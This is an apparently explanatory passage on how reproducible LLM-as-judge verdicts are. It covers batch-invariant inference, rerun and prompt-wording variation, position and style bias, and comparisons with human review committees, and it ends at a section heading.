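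Two runs of the same request can diverge at the first word. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) made small reasoning models begin with "Okay", "Let" or "To" without changing the question. Models that began with "Okay" tended to check their work and wrote much longer answers. On arithmetic in unfamiliar number bases, such as 6 + 3 in base 7, openings of this kind improved performance by up to 60%. On simple questions about capital cities, the extra checking made the answers worse. An AI judge that happens to start in a checking style might similarly catch an error in an essay that it would otherwise have passed.

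Batching doesn't often change the final label. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) tested whether three small models would refuse harmful requests under different batch conditions. An automatic scorer flagged 63 possible changes, but a human reviewer accepted only 17 as real, which implies a rate of about 0.16%. Many of the others were the same refusal in different words.

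### Kernels that ignore the batch

Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of 0, with a length of 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", and eight said "New York City". Both are true, so this first difference would not have mattered to a fact-checker, but the 992 texts later diverged from one another many more times.

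The company then replaced the standard kernels with *batch-invariant* ones, which add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. For most operations, this means always dividing the work the same way. The hardest part is attention, the step in which the model relates a token to the ones before it. Standard kernels may split 1,000 earlier tokens into four equal pieces or some other number, depending on how many cores are free. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of the pieces, so 1,000 tokens always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical.

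The batch-invariant versions were slower in a separate test with a smaller model on one GPU. Standard vLLM took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short texts, the first batch-invariant version took 55, and a version with better attention code took 42.

Batch invariance makes verdicts repeatable, as it does biographies. Kadadekar reran 55 cases that had seemed sensitive to batching. The verdict flipped again in 22 of them under standard vLLM and in none under its batch-invariant mode. Suzuki ran Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model, on a private server and sent it 70 document checks from eight senders at once. With batch invariance off, the full output varied on 58 checks and the label varied on five. With it on, no check's output varied across the 350 responses, and the run took 18% longer.

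Anyone who runs an open-weight judge can now try batch invariance without writing kernels. vLLM offers it as a beta feature that takes one setting to turn on. It supports recent NVIDIA GPUs and some AMD and Intel hardware, and its developers have tested it on models from the DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama and gpt-oss families, among others. SGLang also has a deterministic mode. Support is still incomplete, and Suzuki could not run Qwen3.8-27B in vLLM's batch-invariant mode.

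The slowdown depends heavily on the workload. Xin and colleagues found that the built-in modes of SGLang and vLLM took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. Some of the largest slowdowns occurred on overloaded servers whose queues kept growing. Their own system, Detent, keeps many of the fast kernels but stops the batch from influencing which one the server picks. When they tuned it for each load, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as the standard settings.

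Other designs try to avoid slow kernels. *LLM-42* (2026) points out that with the usual approach, one request that needs a repeatable answer forces the whole batch onto the slower kernels, which cut throughput by 56% in one test. It instead generates text at full speed, checks the tokens using a fixed order of addition, and redoes any that don't match. *CoRun* (2026) pads each batch to a standard shape so that most of the fast kernels always add numbers the same way.

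Batch invariance can even make random sampling repeatable, because a fixed seed produces the same draws when the token probabilities are exactly the same each time. vLLM's documentation gives an example at a temperature of 0.7. But the guarantee covers only one setup. Suzuki's outputs changed with the GPU model and with some server settings, so two institutions running the same open-weight judge on different machines could still disagree. Customers of a hosted model can't use the feature unless the provider turns it on, and *GYROval* (2026) reports that hosted services offer no guarantee of determinism.

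### A preregistered audit

Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, tried to test whether a judge could tell from a partly finished solution if the final answer would be right. They could not answer that question because the judge failed their consistency checks. They had preregistered the checks and their pass marks before collecting the data, and they did not relax the pass marks afterward. Over two campaigns, they made almost 53,000 request attempts to hosted models.

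The first campaign used 80 arithmetic tasks, each with four step-by-step solutions written by another model. The judge, Qwen3.7-plus at a temperature of 0, was given a quarter, half, three quarters or all of a solution. It answered A or B for right or wrong, and the researchers used the probabilities of the two letters to estimate the probability the judge assigned to the solution being correct. They asked each question twice, swapping the letters' meanings the second time, because the swap had tended to reverse the rankings in an earlier version.

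They then repeated a tenth of the tasks and compared the two rankings of each set of four solutions. They required a median Spearman correlation of at least 0.90. The median was 0.40, and 29 of the 31 usable comparisons were below 0.90.

Yet the probabilities had hardly moved. The median change was 0.0067, well within the 0.03 that the researchers allowed. The rankings were unstable because the solutions differed so little. In about 84% of the tasks, the four solutions were all right or all wrong. The two closest probabilities in a set typically differed by about 0.0000000003, and 12 of the 32 sets contained exact ties. A change of 0.0067 is easily enough to reorder solutions that close together.

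The test would still have failed with more sampling. Zhu and Zhang simulated replacing each probability with the average of up to 500 yes-or-no answers. With 500 answers per average, which would have taken 748,000 calls, none of the 500 simulated experiments reached the required correlation. Averaging reduces noise, but it can't put two tied solutions in a meaningful order.

In the second campaign, the judge ranked ten solutions in a single answer. The researchers sent 100 requests, waited at least 24 hours, and sent the same 100 again. They required 99% of the rankings to be identical, but 78% were. Half of the 22 changed rankings differed only by one swap between neighbors, and 98.6% of all pairs of solutions kept their order. The top choice changed for 5 of the 100 requests, so the inconsistency would have affected someone who needed only the best solution less often than someone who needed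 the full ranking.

To test whether overnight changes at the provider cause the inconsistency, Zhu and Zhang sent the same requests five times on each of two days. The median share of identical rankings was 0.805 for runs on the same day and 0.800 for runs on different days. When they repeated the test over five more days, the shares were 0.815 and 0.810. One of those days was noticeably less consistent, at 0.780, but nothing the researchers recorded beforehand would have predicted this. On the days they sampled, rankings already differed between runs on the same day, and waiting until the next day added almost no further disagreement.

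They also sent the 100 requests to four providers. Some providers return a *system fingerprint*, a code that is supposed to identify the setup that produced an answer, so the researchers checked whether it predicted consistency.

| Provider | Model | Identical rankings on the same day (median) | System fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.879 | One value throughout |
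| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 0.850 | 19 values in one day |
| Qwen | Qwen3.7-plus | 0.775 | None |
| Mistral | Mistral Small | 0.740 | None |

The fingerprint was little help in predicting whether runs would agree. At OpenAI, runs with matching fingerprints agreed 85.4% of the time, compared with 88.4% for runs with different fingerprints. About 12% of DeepSeek's rankings changed even though its fingerprint stayed the same. In the original next-day test, all the other recorded details, such as the model name and the reason each answer ended, were also the same for both sets of requests, so a customer could not have used them to detect a change.

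Finally, Zhu and Zhang tried an open-weight judge on their own server, with vLLM's batch-invariant mode turned on. When requests arrived one at a time, 1.28% of the rankings disagreed. With eight other streams of requests running in the background, 10.75% did, about the same rate as at the steadiest hosted provider. These figures leave out malformed rankings, and counting those as disagreements raises the rates to 7.2% and 17.0%.

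This conflicts with Suzuki's result, where eight simultaneous senders changed nothing. A server whose output depends on its load is by definition not batch-invariant, so the feature most likely did not fully work on Zhu and Zhang's setup. They used vLLM 0.11.0, which had an early version of the feature, on a consumer-grade GPU. Xin and colleagues tested version 0.26.0 on data-center GPUs with other models, and its batch-invariant mode passed all their checks. No one has changed the version, the hardware and the model one at a time to find out which caused the difference. An operator therefore needs to test a judge under realistic load even with batch-invariant mode on.

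The private-server test shows that load can produce about as much disagreement as the hosted services do. Customers can't see how busy those services are, so the test doesn't prove that load causes their disagreement.

The audit's task also produced what Zhu and Zhang acknowledge was a worst case, with solutions so similar that the smallest disturbance could reorder them. Requiring the whole ranking to match made the test stricter still, since ten solutions form 45 pairs and one swap counts as a failure. A judge could be much steadier when separating good essays from bad ones, but ranking ten strong grant applications would put it in conditions closer to the audit's.

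## How often verdicts change when nothing else does

Estimates of how often verdicts change on a rerun differ widely, even between two studies that used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions with pairs of chatbot answers. For each pair, the judge picks the better answer or declares a tie.

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) sent 761 of these comparisons three times to each of three open-weight judges, at a temperature of 0.6. They measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Alpha was 0.27 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.51 for a Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and 0.56 for Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B, the most consistent of the three, gave the same verdict all three times on only 61.3% of the comparisons.

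Norman and colleagues found much more consistent verdicts in a 2026 study of 21 judges and about 541,000 judgments. For 17 of the judges, they repeated all 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons three to five times. They set the temperature to 0, turned off or limited the models' built-in reasoning where they could, and disabled caching so that stored answers wouldn't be counted as new ones. The test-retest score averaged 0.944, and 15 of the 17 judges scored above 0.9. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 harder comparisons in which one answer is objectively better, the average was 0.913, and 10 of the 17 scored above 0.9.

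*The Coin Flip Judge?* covers only 29 comparisons but repeats each one 50 times, at a temperature of 1. The judges were two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. On average, 13.6% of the runs on a question went against its most common verdict.

The Colorado question is one of 500 that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme drew from federal appeals cases in which one of three judges had dissented. They called a question unstable for a model if at least one of the model's 20 answers differed from the rest. Claude 3.5 was unstable on 53 questions (10.6%), GPT-4o on 215 (43.0%) and Gemini 1.5 on 252 (50.4%). These were leading models in early 2025, so the rates don't describe current ones.

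The four studies report different statistics. The table gives estimates, calculated from their published results, of the chance that two consumers who each ask once get different verdicts.

| Study | Judge | Cases | Temperature | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norman and colleagues | Average of 17 | MT-Bench | 0 | About 6% |
| Norman and colleagues | Average of 17 | JudgeBench | 0 | About 9% |
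| Blair-Stanek and Van Durme | Claude 3.5 | Split appeals | 0 | 1–6% |
| Blair-Stanek and Van Durme | GPT-4o | Split appeals | 0 | 4–23% |
| Blair-Stanek and Van Durme | Gemini 1.5 | Split appeals | 0 | 5–27% |
| *The Coin Flip Judge?* | Average of two | Close pairs of answers | 1 | Around 20% |
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | Qwen3-32B | MT-Bench | 0.6 | At least 26% |

The legal figures are ranges because the 20 runs of an unstable question could have split anywhere between 19–1 and 10–10. Two runs picked at random would disagree 10% of the time in the first case and 53% in the second. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 had many questions with only one or two dissenting answers, so their true figures are probably in the lower half of the range.

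### Why the figures differ

Temperature explains part of the gap. When *The Coin Flip Judge?* repeated its comparisons at a temperature of 0, the share of runs against the majority fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. In *Same Input, Different Scores*, Lau (2026) had five models score answers from a company's chatbot ten times at a temperature of 1 and ten times at 0. Lowering the temperature removed nearly all the variation in Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores and some of it in the two GPT models' scores. It made little difference to the two Claude models, and Claude Haiku 4.5's scores for completeness varied slightly more at 0.

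The two MT-Bench studies also differed in their use of reasoning. Two of Haldar and Hockenmaier's judges are reasoning models, and a long chain of reasoning gives a verdict more chances to change. But their least steady judge, Llama 3.1, isn't a reasoning model, so reasoning can't be the whole explanation. Norman and colleagues caution that their results may not hold with reasoning turned on. Users of current models that always reason and sample can't reproduce the conditions that gave the steadiest results.

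An AI judge's verdict changes most often on cases it rates as nearly even, and some researchers choose such cases on purpose. The answers in *The Coin Flip Judge?* were so similar in quality that the AI judges gave the two sets average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The legal questions had divided human judges. Zhu and Zhang's audit is an extreme example because its solutions were nearly tied. We can learn little from the rates in these studies about how often verdicts would change on a batch of essays that runs from excellent to unreadable.

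A case that is close for one model may not be close for another. If instability in each model had been unrelated to instability in the others, about 12 of the 500 legal questions would have been unstable for all three by chance. The actual number was 24, but the correlations between the models' stability were all below 0.2. A lawyer therefore can't predict which questions a given model will answer inconsistently from their difficulty alone. Longer questions were no less stable for GPT-4o or Claude 3.5, and only slightly less stable for Gemini 1.5.

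A study that calls a case unstable after any disagreement between runs will find more unstable cases the more runs it uses. Suppose a judge returns "yes" on a case with probability 0.95. The chance of at least one disagreement is 9.5% with two runs, 14% with three, and 64% with 20. The number of runs is one reason Gemini 1.5's 50.4% looks so much worse than the other results.

Norman and colleagues label their test-retest score as Krippendorff's alpha, but it appears to be raw agreement, the share of pairs of runs that give the same verdict. When three runs split two to one, one of the three runs departs from the majority and two of the three pairs disagree, so pairs disagree twice as often as runs depart. For GPT-5.4 on MT-Bench, 3.5% of runs departed from the majority, and the test-retest score was 0.068 below 1, almost exactly double. With three unordered labels, random verdicts disagree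 at most two-thirds of the time, so an average raw agreement of 0.944 corresponds to an alpha of at most 0.92. That is still far above Haldar and Hockenmaier's 0.56, so the choice of statistic explains only a little of the gap.

How often a verdict changes depends partly on the scale. A judge whose ratings of an essay vary between 68 and 73 out of 100 will rarely repeat a rating exactly. On a five-point scale where everything from 61 to 80 is a 4, the same judge will look consistent, because all of those ratings become a 4. But an essay rated near 80 will switch between 4 and 5, and each change is a fifth of the scale.

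Choosing between two answers is the coarsest scale, so a small change in a judge's assessment can reverse its verdict. *The Coin Flip Judge?* also had its judges score each answer separately 50 times, from 1 to 10. Repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, while the average scores of the two answers to a question typically differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. That much noise is enough to reverse the order often. When comparing two answers, the judges could have declared a tie but usually picked a winner.

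The wording of the criterion also affects how consistent judges are. Haldar and Hockenmaier's judges agreed with themselves more when checking whether a summary was consistent with its source (alpha from 0.33 to 0.79) than when comparing chatbot answers. When rating summaries from 1 to 5, the DeepSeek and Qwen3 judges were fairly steady on coherence and factual consistency but very unsteady on fluency. In Lau's study, scores for completeness varied more than those for relevance or accuracy. One model rated an answer as complete because the answer explained why the chatbot couldn't provide a diagram, while another marked it down for not suggesting an alternative. If a rubric doesn't settle such questions, a single judge can also answer them differently from run to run.

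The evidence is mixed on whether newer models are steadier. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's study, the newest judge, Qwen3-32B, did best on most tasks. But the steadiest judge Norman and colleagues tested was Qwen 3 8B, one of the smallest, at 0.992 on MT-Bench. GPT-4.1 scored 0.955 on that benchmark, and the later GPT-5.4 scored 0.932. On the harder JudgeBench, GPT-5.4 was steadier, scoring 0.933 to GPT-4.1's 0.891.

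Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also tested OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model with a fixed temperature of 1. It was unstable on 14 of 50 questions, or 28%, compared with 43% for GPT-4o at a temperature of 0. They could not tell whether reasoning caused the lower rate, and with only 50 questions, the margin of error was plus or minus 12 percentage points.

### A few cases close to a coin flip

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the 13.6% average comes mostly from a minority of unstable questions. On the median question, only 4% of one judge's runs and 6% of the other's differed from that judge's most common verdict. GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on 8 of the 29 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini never did on 10. But each judge had eight questions on which more than 20% of runs differed from its most common verdict. On one reasoning question, the figure for GPT-4.1-mini was 56%, which is possible because,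 with three possible verdicts, the most common one can have less than half the runs.

The paper takes its average to mean that about one evaluation in seven would change if rerun. This understates how often two consumers would get different verdicts, because either of them could get the minority verdict. If 20% of the runs on a question go against the majority, two independent runs disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8).

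Not all of these flips are rerun variation, because the study shuffled the order of the two answers between runs and some judges favor whichever comes first. A judge that always chose the first answer would disagree with its own majority verdict on about half the runs, even if it returned the same output for every identical request. One question still had a flip rate of 50% at a temperature of 0, which may well be such a case.

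Lau found a similar pattern in scores. At a temperature of 1, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave most answers an accuracy score of 1, the maximum, on nearly every run. For a few answers, it gave 1 on some runs and 0 on others. The average spread over all the questions was low, but a company that used the score to decide which answers to send would have sent or blocked those few by chance.

The same unevenness makes it hard to recommend how many times to repeat a judgment. *The Coin Flip Judge?* draws smaller samples from its 50 runs and checks how often a sample's majority verdict matches the majority verdict of all 50.

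| Questions | Runs needed to match 90% of the time | Runs needed to match 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 3 | 11 |
| The 14 steadiest | 1 | 3 |
| The other 15 | 15 | More than 50 |

A single run matched 86.6% of the time. The figure of 11 runs is an average over this set of questions, and few individual questions need about that many. If a judge favors one of two verdicts with probability 0.9, a majority of three runs finds the favored verdict 97% of the time. Reaching 95% takes seven runs at a probability of 0.8, about 65 at 0.6, and about 270 at 0.55. If the judge is undecided, neither verdict is favored and the result of the vote is random.

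### Two committees at NeurIPS

Human judgments also vary, and NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice measured how much. In 2014, its organizers had two independent committees review the same 10% of submissions. In 2021, the program chairs ran a similar experiment, which they describe in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023). The two committees made different acceptance decisions on 25.9% of the shared papers in 2014 and 23.0% in 2021, according to *The Review Lottery* (2026).

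A disagreement rate of 23% is worse than it sounds, because most submissions are rejected. Suppose each committee accepts a quarter of the papers. If both chose at random, they would disagree on 37.5%. With 23% disagreement, each committee alone accepts 11.5% of all submissions, so nearly half of the papers that one committee accepts are rejected by the other. Cohen's kappa would be about 0.39. The program chairs concluded that being more selective would make the conference's decisions more arbitrary, but that accepting more papers would not make much difference.

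In *APRES*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would be more consistent than the NeurIPS committees. A model reviewed each paper, then made up to 20,000 comparisons between randomly chosen pairs. The researchers turned the results into ratings, using a method developed for chess players, and counted the top quarter of papers as accepted. They compared the decisions from two runs of the same model, and from different models. Two models from the same company, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, disagreed less often than the committees had. Many pairs from different companies also did better than the committees, but some did worse, in some cases agreeing less often than if they had picked papers at random.

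Some model pipelines are steadier than human committees, but the comparison favors the models in two ways. First, each paper's rating combines many comparisons, which averages out much of the noise in any one of them. Second, running one model twice is like asking the same committee twice, whereas the NeurIPS experiments used different people with different opinions. The closest equivalent to a second committee is a model from another company, and results were least consistent when the models came from different companies.

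On MT-Bench, Haldar and Hockenmaier calculated an alpha of 0.48 between different human raters, below the 0.56 between runs of Qwen3-32B. These figures should be compared with caution, because the first measures agreement between different people and the second measures one model's agreement with itself. A fair comparison would require the same people to rate the same answers again, and the researchers point out that existing benchmarks don't include such data.

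### Repeated reviews of one paper

A conference decision combines several reviews, but an author who asks a model for feedback may see only one. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had six models review each of ten submissions to another machine-learning conference, ICLR 2026, ten times. Each review ended with an overall score from 1 to 10. The table gives the standard deviation of repeated scores for one paper and the typical difference this implies between two reviews (√2 times as large). The last column comes from the study's main experiment, which used lightly reworded versions of 504 submissions.

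| Model | Spread of scores for one paper | Typical difference between two reviews | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.48 | 0.7 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.7 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3 VL | 0.49 | 0.7 | 8.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.52 | 0.7 | 7.2 |
| GLM 4.7 | 0.85 | 1.2 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.24 | 1.8 | 4.7 |

The researchers counted any score above 4.5 as an acceptance. If scores follow a bell curve, a paper that averages 5 over many reviews by a given model would fail about 15% of reviews by GPT-5.5 and 34% by Gemini 3.5 Flash. Qwen3 VL would almost never reject a paper that it scores 8 on average. But 8 is that model's average for all papers, so its decisions are steady mainly because it accepts nearly everything. Reviews can also change when a provider replaces the model, which these repeated reviews by a single version don't measure.

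The instructions also affect the spread. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (Georgantas, 2026) compared two ways of having GPT-5.4 score ICLR submissions from 0 to 100. One was a single paragraph asking how good the paper was. The other was AIPR, a commercial system with a rubric of about 2,200 words, a second pass to check the first, and an overall score calculated from separate ratings. The median standard deviation across repeated scores was 2.8 points with the short prompt and 0.7 with AIPR. Georgantas owns AIPR, and the test covered only ten papers, with two reruns of each, but the difference was fairly consistent across the papers.

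AIPR's scores also differ less from one paper to another. Even the lowest-scoring fifth of papers got up to 70 points. Georgantas considers this compression a feature, since a stable score near the conference's standard is easier to act on than a noisy one. But it weakens the reliability claim, because squeezing all scores into a quarter of the range would also cut the spread between runs to a quarter, without making the system any better at telling papers apart. The fairer test is whether the scores separate accepted papers from rejected ones. AIPR scored an accepted paper above a rejected one 87% of the time and the short prompt did so 80% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

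### Steady judges with strong biases

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small open-weight models score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times on 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5 7B on 92.3%. Nine people scored the same answers and agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.967. The models' correlations with the human average were only 0.275 and 0.340. Llama 3 also scored the answers 23 points too high on average, and Qwen2.5 nearly 10 points. GPT-2, a very small, old model, wrote the answers. Most real judging tasks involve better writing, so the errors may differ in size there.

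Norman and colleagues found that the steadiest judge in their study was also the most biased by position. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest score of 0.992 on MT-Bench, but it chose the first answer at a rate 19 percentage points away from an even split. When the researchers swapped the two answers, its verdict changed on 18.9% of the MT-Bench comparisons and 36.7% of those in JudgeBench. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 and had a bias of 12.5 points. Position bias can make a judge look steadier, because a judge that favors one position strongly enough gives the same verdict every time, however close the answers are.

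A judge can be consistent without being biased. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.958 on MT-Bench with a position bias of only 0.4 points. Removing the randomness doesn't make a judge more accurate, either. When Haldar and Hockenmaier turned off sampling for the summary checks, the three judges matched human labels 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points less often than in an average sampled run. They call this a loss of performance, but the differences are no larger than the usual variation between runs, so turning off sampling probably made no real difference to accuracy.

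A bias can also affect a judge that agrees well with people. In the study by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was one of the steadiest reviewers, and its scores matched human reviewers' scores more closely than those reviewers matched each other. The researchers then had another model write a more confident and a more cautious version of each of the 504 papers, with instructions to keep the scientific content the same. Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher for 40% of the papers and the cautious version higher for 6%. It accepted only the confident version of 21.0% of the papers, and only the cautious version of 2.8%.

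Some of that preference may be reasonable, since a reviewer could fairly take "may suggest" as a weaker claim than "shows". The cautious versions had 13.6 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals. But both versions were meant to present the same evidence, and an author who writes cautiously would repeatedly get the lower score.

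## Rewording, reordering and reformatting the question

People who separately ask the same model for a judgment rarely word the question the same way. A model calculates each token's probability from the exact text before it, so even a change that a human reader would barely notice can shift the result. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives examples of such changes to a question about which business model an investor thinks is "more likely to succeed". One version replaces that phrase with "more probable to succeed", and another moves the investor's viewpoint to the end of the sentence.

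Suppose a judge says "yes" with probability *p*ₐ under one wording and *p*ᵦ under another. The chance that two consumers who use different wordings get different verdicts is

*p*ₐ(1 − *p*ᵦ) + *p*ᵦ(1 − *p*ₐ)

Suppose a model answers yes to a yes-or-no question with probability 0.9 under one wording and 0.4 under another. Two people who use different wordings would get different answers 58% of the time, compared with 18% if both used the first wording and 48% if both used the second. Rerunning either wording alone would therefore understate the problem.

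Consumers can also list the options in a different order or ask for the answer in a different format. The style of the material being judged can matter too, and consumers may have no control over it.

### Nine ways to ask about an insurance claim

In a US case about a contractor's insurance, Judge Kevin Newsom asked language models, "What is the ordinary meaning of landscaping?" In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026) tested whether the form of such a question affects the answer. They gave 15 models 138 short insurance disputes, each in nine forms. Some forms asked directly whether the policy covered the claim, some asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, and two forms offered lettered options. They determined each verdict from the probabilities of the model's first token.

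Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same verdict in all nine forms. GPT-4 was the most consistent model. It gave the same verdict in all nine forms for 5 disputes and in eight of the nine for another 63, together about half of the disputes.

Some of the forms, such as asking whether the model disagrees that John is *not* covered, would confuse people too. Four forms accounted for 67% of the minority verdicts, and three of those four used "disagree" or a negated statement. But the other five forms agreed in only 33% of cases.

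The table shows how often two versions of Llama 70B found that the policy covered the claim. The base version was not trained to follow instructions.

| Form of the question | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Is John covered, yes or no? | 20% | 43% |
| Is John covered, no or yes? | 7% | 45% |
| Is John not covered? | 14% | 87% |
| Do you agree that John is covered? | 67% | 1% |
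| Do you disagree that John is covered? | 67% | 93% |
| A. Covered, B. Not covered | 83% | 32% |
| A. Not covered, B. Covered | 4% | 34% |

The base version mostly chose option A, whatever A stood for. Instruction tuning nearly removed that effect from the totals, though individual verdicts may still have changed. The tuned version instead seems to lean toward "no". In 99% of the disputes it did not agree that John was covered, and in 93% it did not disagree either.

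Purushothama and colleagues warn that such differences invite "prompt shopping", or rewording the question to get a chosen verdict. Their results probably overstate the problem for current models. Most of the models they tested are small or old, and none could reason before answering, an ability that might help with negation.

People are also sensitive to wording. On one set of questions in the *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), people gave the same answer to different paraphrases about 85% of the time. A model called Scout did so about 90% of the time, and the other eight models always did. Reversing the options in a survey question about attention to politics changed the share of people choosing one answer by 4.4 percentage points. The change was at most half a point for Scout and for the OpenAI and Qwen models, but 10.6 points for Mistral. Some models are steadier than people when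 the rewording is simple. But Scout gave contradictory answers to about 21% of personality items that stated opposite things, a problem similar to the one with negated insurance questions.

### Why judging more cases doesn't help

*Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) compared the effect of changing the prompt with that of rerunning the same one. Six models reviewed 984 papers submitted to a review system for computational linguistics conferences, scoring each from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. The researchers wrote five review prompts. The shortest only asked for a review, while others added the acceptance rate, the reviewing guidelines or the role of a senior expert. They ran four of the models three times with each prompt.

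Each model's average error, meaning the gap between its scores and the human reviewers' average, had a standard deviation of about 0.02 points across reruns of one prompt and up to about 0.25 across different prompts. GPT-5.4-mini's error on accepted papers was 0.58 with its best prompt but averaged 0.88 over all five. No prompt was best for every model, so a conference couldn't solve the problem by copying the prompt that worked for another model.

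Individual papers' scores still changed between reruns. At least one of the three scores differed for 40.5% of papers, and for 22.1% the scores were more than half a point apart. These differences mostly cancel in an average over 984 papers. The effect of a harsher prompt doesn't cancel, because it lowers many scores at once. The five prompts also gave the models different information, so this comparison doesn't test rewording alone.

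Messing explains what this does to a stated margin of error. Leaving out differences between judges and temperatures, the variance of an average over *N* cases, *W* wordings and *R* runs is

case/*N* + wording/*W* + case-by-wording/(*N* × *W*) + rerun/(*N* × *W* × *R*)

A larger *N* shrinks every term except the second. If the judge sees only one wording, *W* is 1 and the full wording variance remains no matter how many cases it assesses.

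Suppose a team wants to know what share of a chatbot's answers are unsafe. Single verdicts have a standard deviation of 50 percentage points, and rewording the question typically shifts the overall share by 2 points. With 100 answers, a team that ignores wording calculates a standard error of 5 points, close to the true 5.4. With 10,000 answers, it calculates 0.5 points, but the true figure is about 2.1. The team's 95% interval would then contain the average over all wordings only about 37% of the time.

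Messing found the same pattern in 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers. Three models judged each pair under five wordings. The 95% intervals based on one judge and one wording were reasonably reliable with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the average over all the judges and wordings only 78% of the time. Some of that shortfall comes from the choice of judge.

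On the safety benchmark that Messing analyzed, wording had a negligible effect on average. But the interaction between wording and judge accounted for 12.4% of the variance, so a rewording could make one judge harsher and another more lenient.

*ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to choose the number of wordings. A team tests a reference model with about 100 wordings, then looks for the smallest random sample whose mean and variance are usually close to those of the full set. The paper suggests an error of at most one percentage point, with at least 90% probability. To meet that standard for the mean alone, a team needs about 11 wordings if accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points across wordings, and about three if it is 1 point. The researchers found that the number depended on both the model and the test. The method applies to a model's average score, so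 a consumer who wants a verdict on one essay can't assume the same number is enough.

### The style of the material

Even if everyone who relies on a model uses the same prompt, the people whose cases it judges write differently. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) tested the effect of these differences with 1,000 complaints to a US consumer finance regulator. Two models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles, under instructions to keep every fact. The styles combined different ages, locations, levels of education and social positions. Three systems then decided whether the complainant should get money, some other remedy or nothing. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each returned one label, while a model called Jev returned a probability for each remedy.

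GPT-4o-mini made different decisions about money for two style versions of the same complaint 3.8% of the time, GPT-5-mini 6.3% of the time, and Jev 2.6% to 3.3% of the time. These rates look small partly because few complaints get money. GPT-4o-mini awarded it to 8.6% of versions and GPT-5-mini to 11.4%. If one version of a complaint wins money, another version would therefore be denied it about 22% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 28% with GPT-5-mini.

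Some of this is rerun variation. When GPT-4o-mini judged identical texts again later, 2.8% of its decisions changed, counting all three remedies.

The study separates such arbitrary differences from bias against a group. Suppose that in 100 complaints, a change of style turns three refusals into payments and three payments into refusals. Both styles lead to payment equally often, so there is no group gap, but six complainants get a different decision because of how they wrote. The disagreement rate counts all six changes, but they cancel out in the group gap, which is a net difference.

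Priest found that older, college-educated and higher-status styles got slightly more generous remedies, but no gap between groups in the rate of monetary awards was above half a percentage point. To measure how much of the variation came from social style, Priest compared Jev's probabilities for several kinds of pairs.

| Pair of inputs | Probability that moved between remedies |
|---|---|
| The same text twice | 2.1 points |
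| The same text with the options reversed | 5.8 points |
| Two paraphrases in the same social style | 9.1 points |
| Two paraphrases in different social styles | 9.2 points |

Changing the social style added almost nothing to the effect of paraphrasing. In a fuller analysis, style effects that appeared in both rewriting models' versions explained 1.6% of the variance within complaints. That figure may be too low, because another 39% of the variance, mostly due to paraphrasing, could include style effects that differed between the two models.

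When GPT-4o-mini first rewrote every complaint in one plain style, the gaps in its decisions by education and social position fell by 94% and 87%. But its decisions on individual complaints did not become detectably more consistent, perhaps because the standard version is itself another paraphrase.

The systems did respond to the facts. Priest also compared a version of each complaint that included a documented bank error and a dollar loss with one that weakened the case. The difference in remedies between these versions was at least 49 times the largest difference between styles.

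In *Review Arcade*, a model revised each paper over ten rounds in response to automated reviews, making only superficial edits. Scores rose for 36% of the papers and fell for 22%. When the same model reviewed the unedited papers again, scores rose for 27% and fell for 28%, so the edits did help, but much less than the 36% suggests.

### Benchmarks that require consistency

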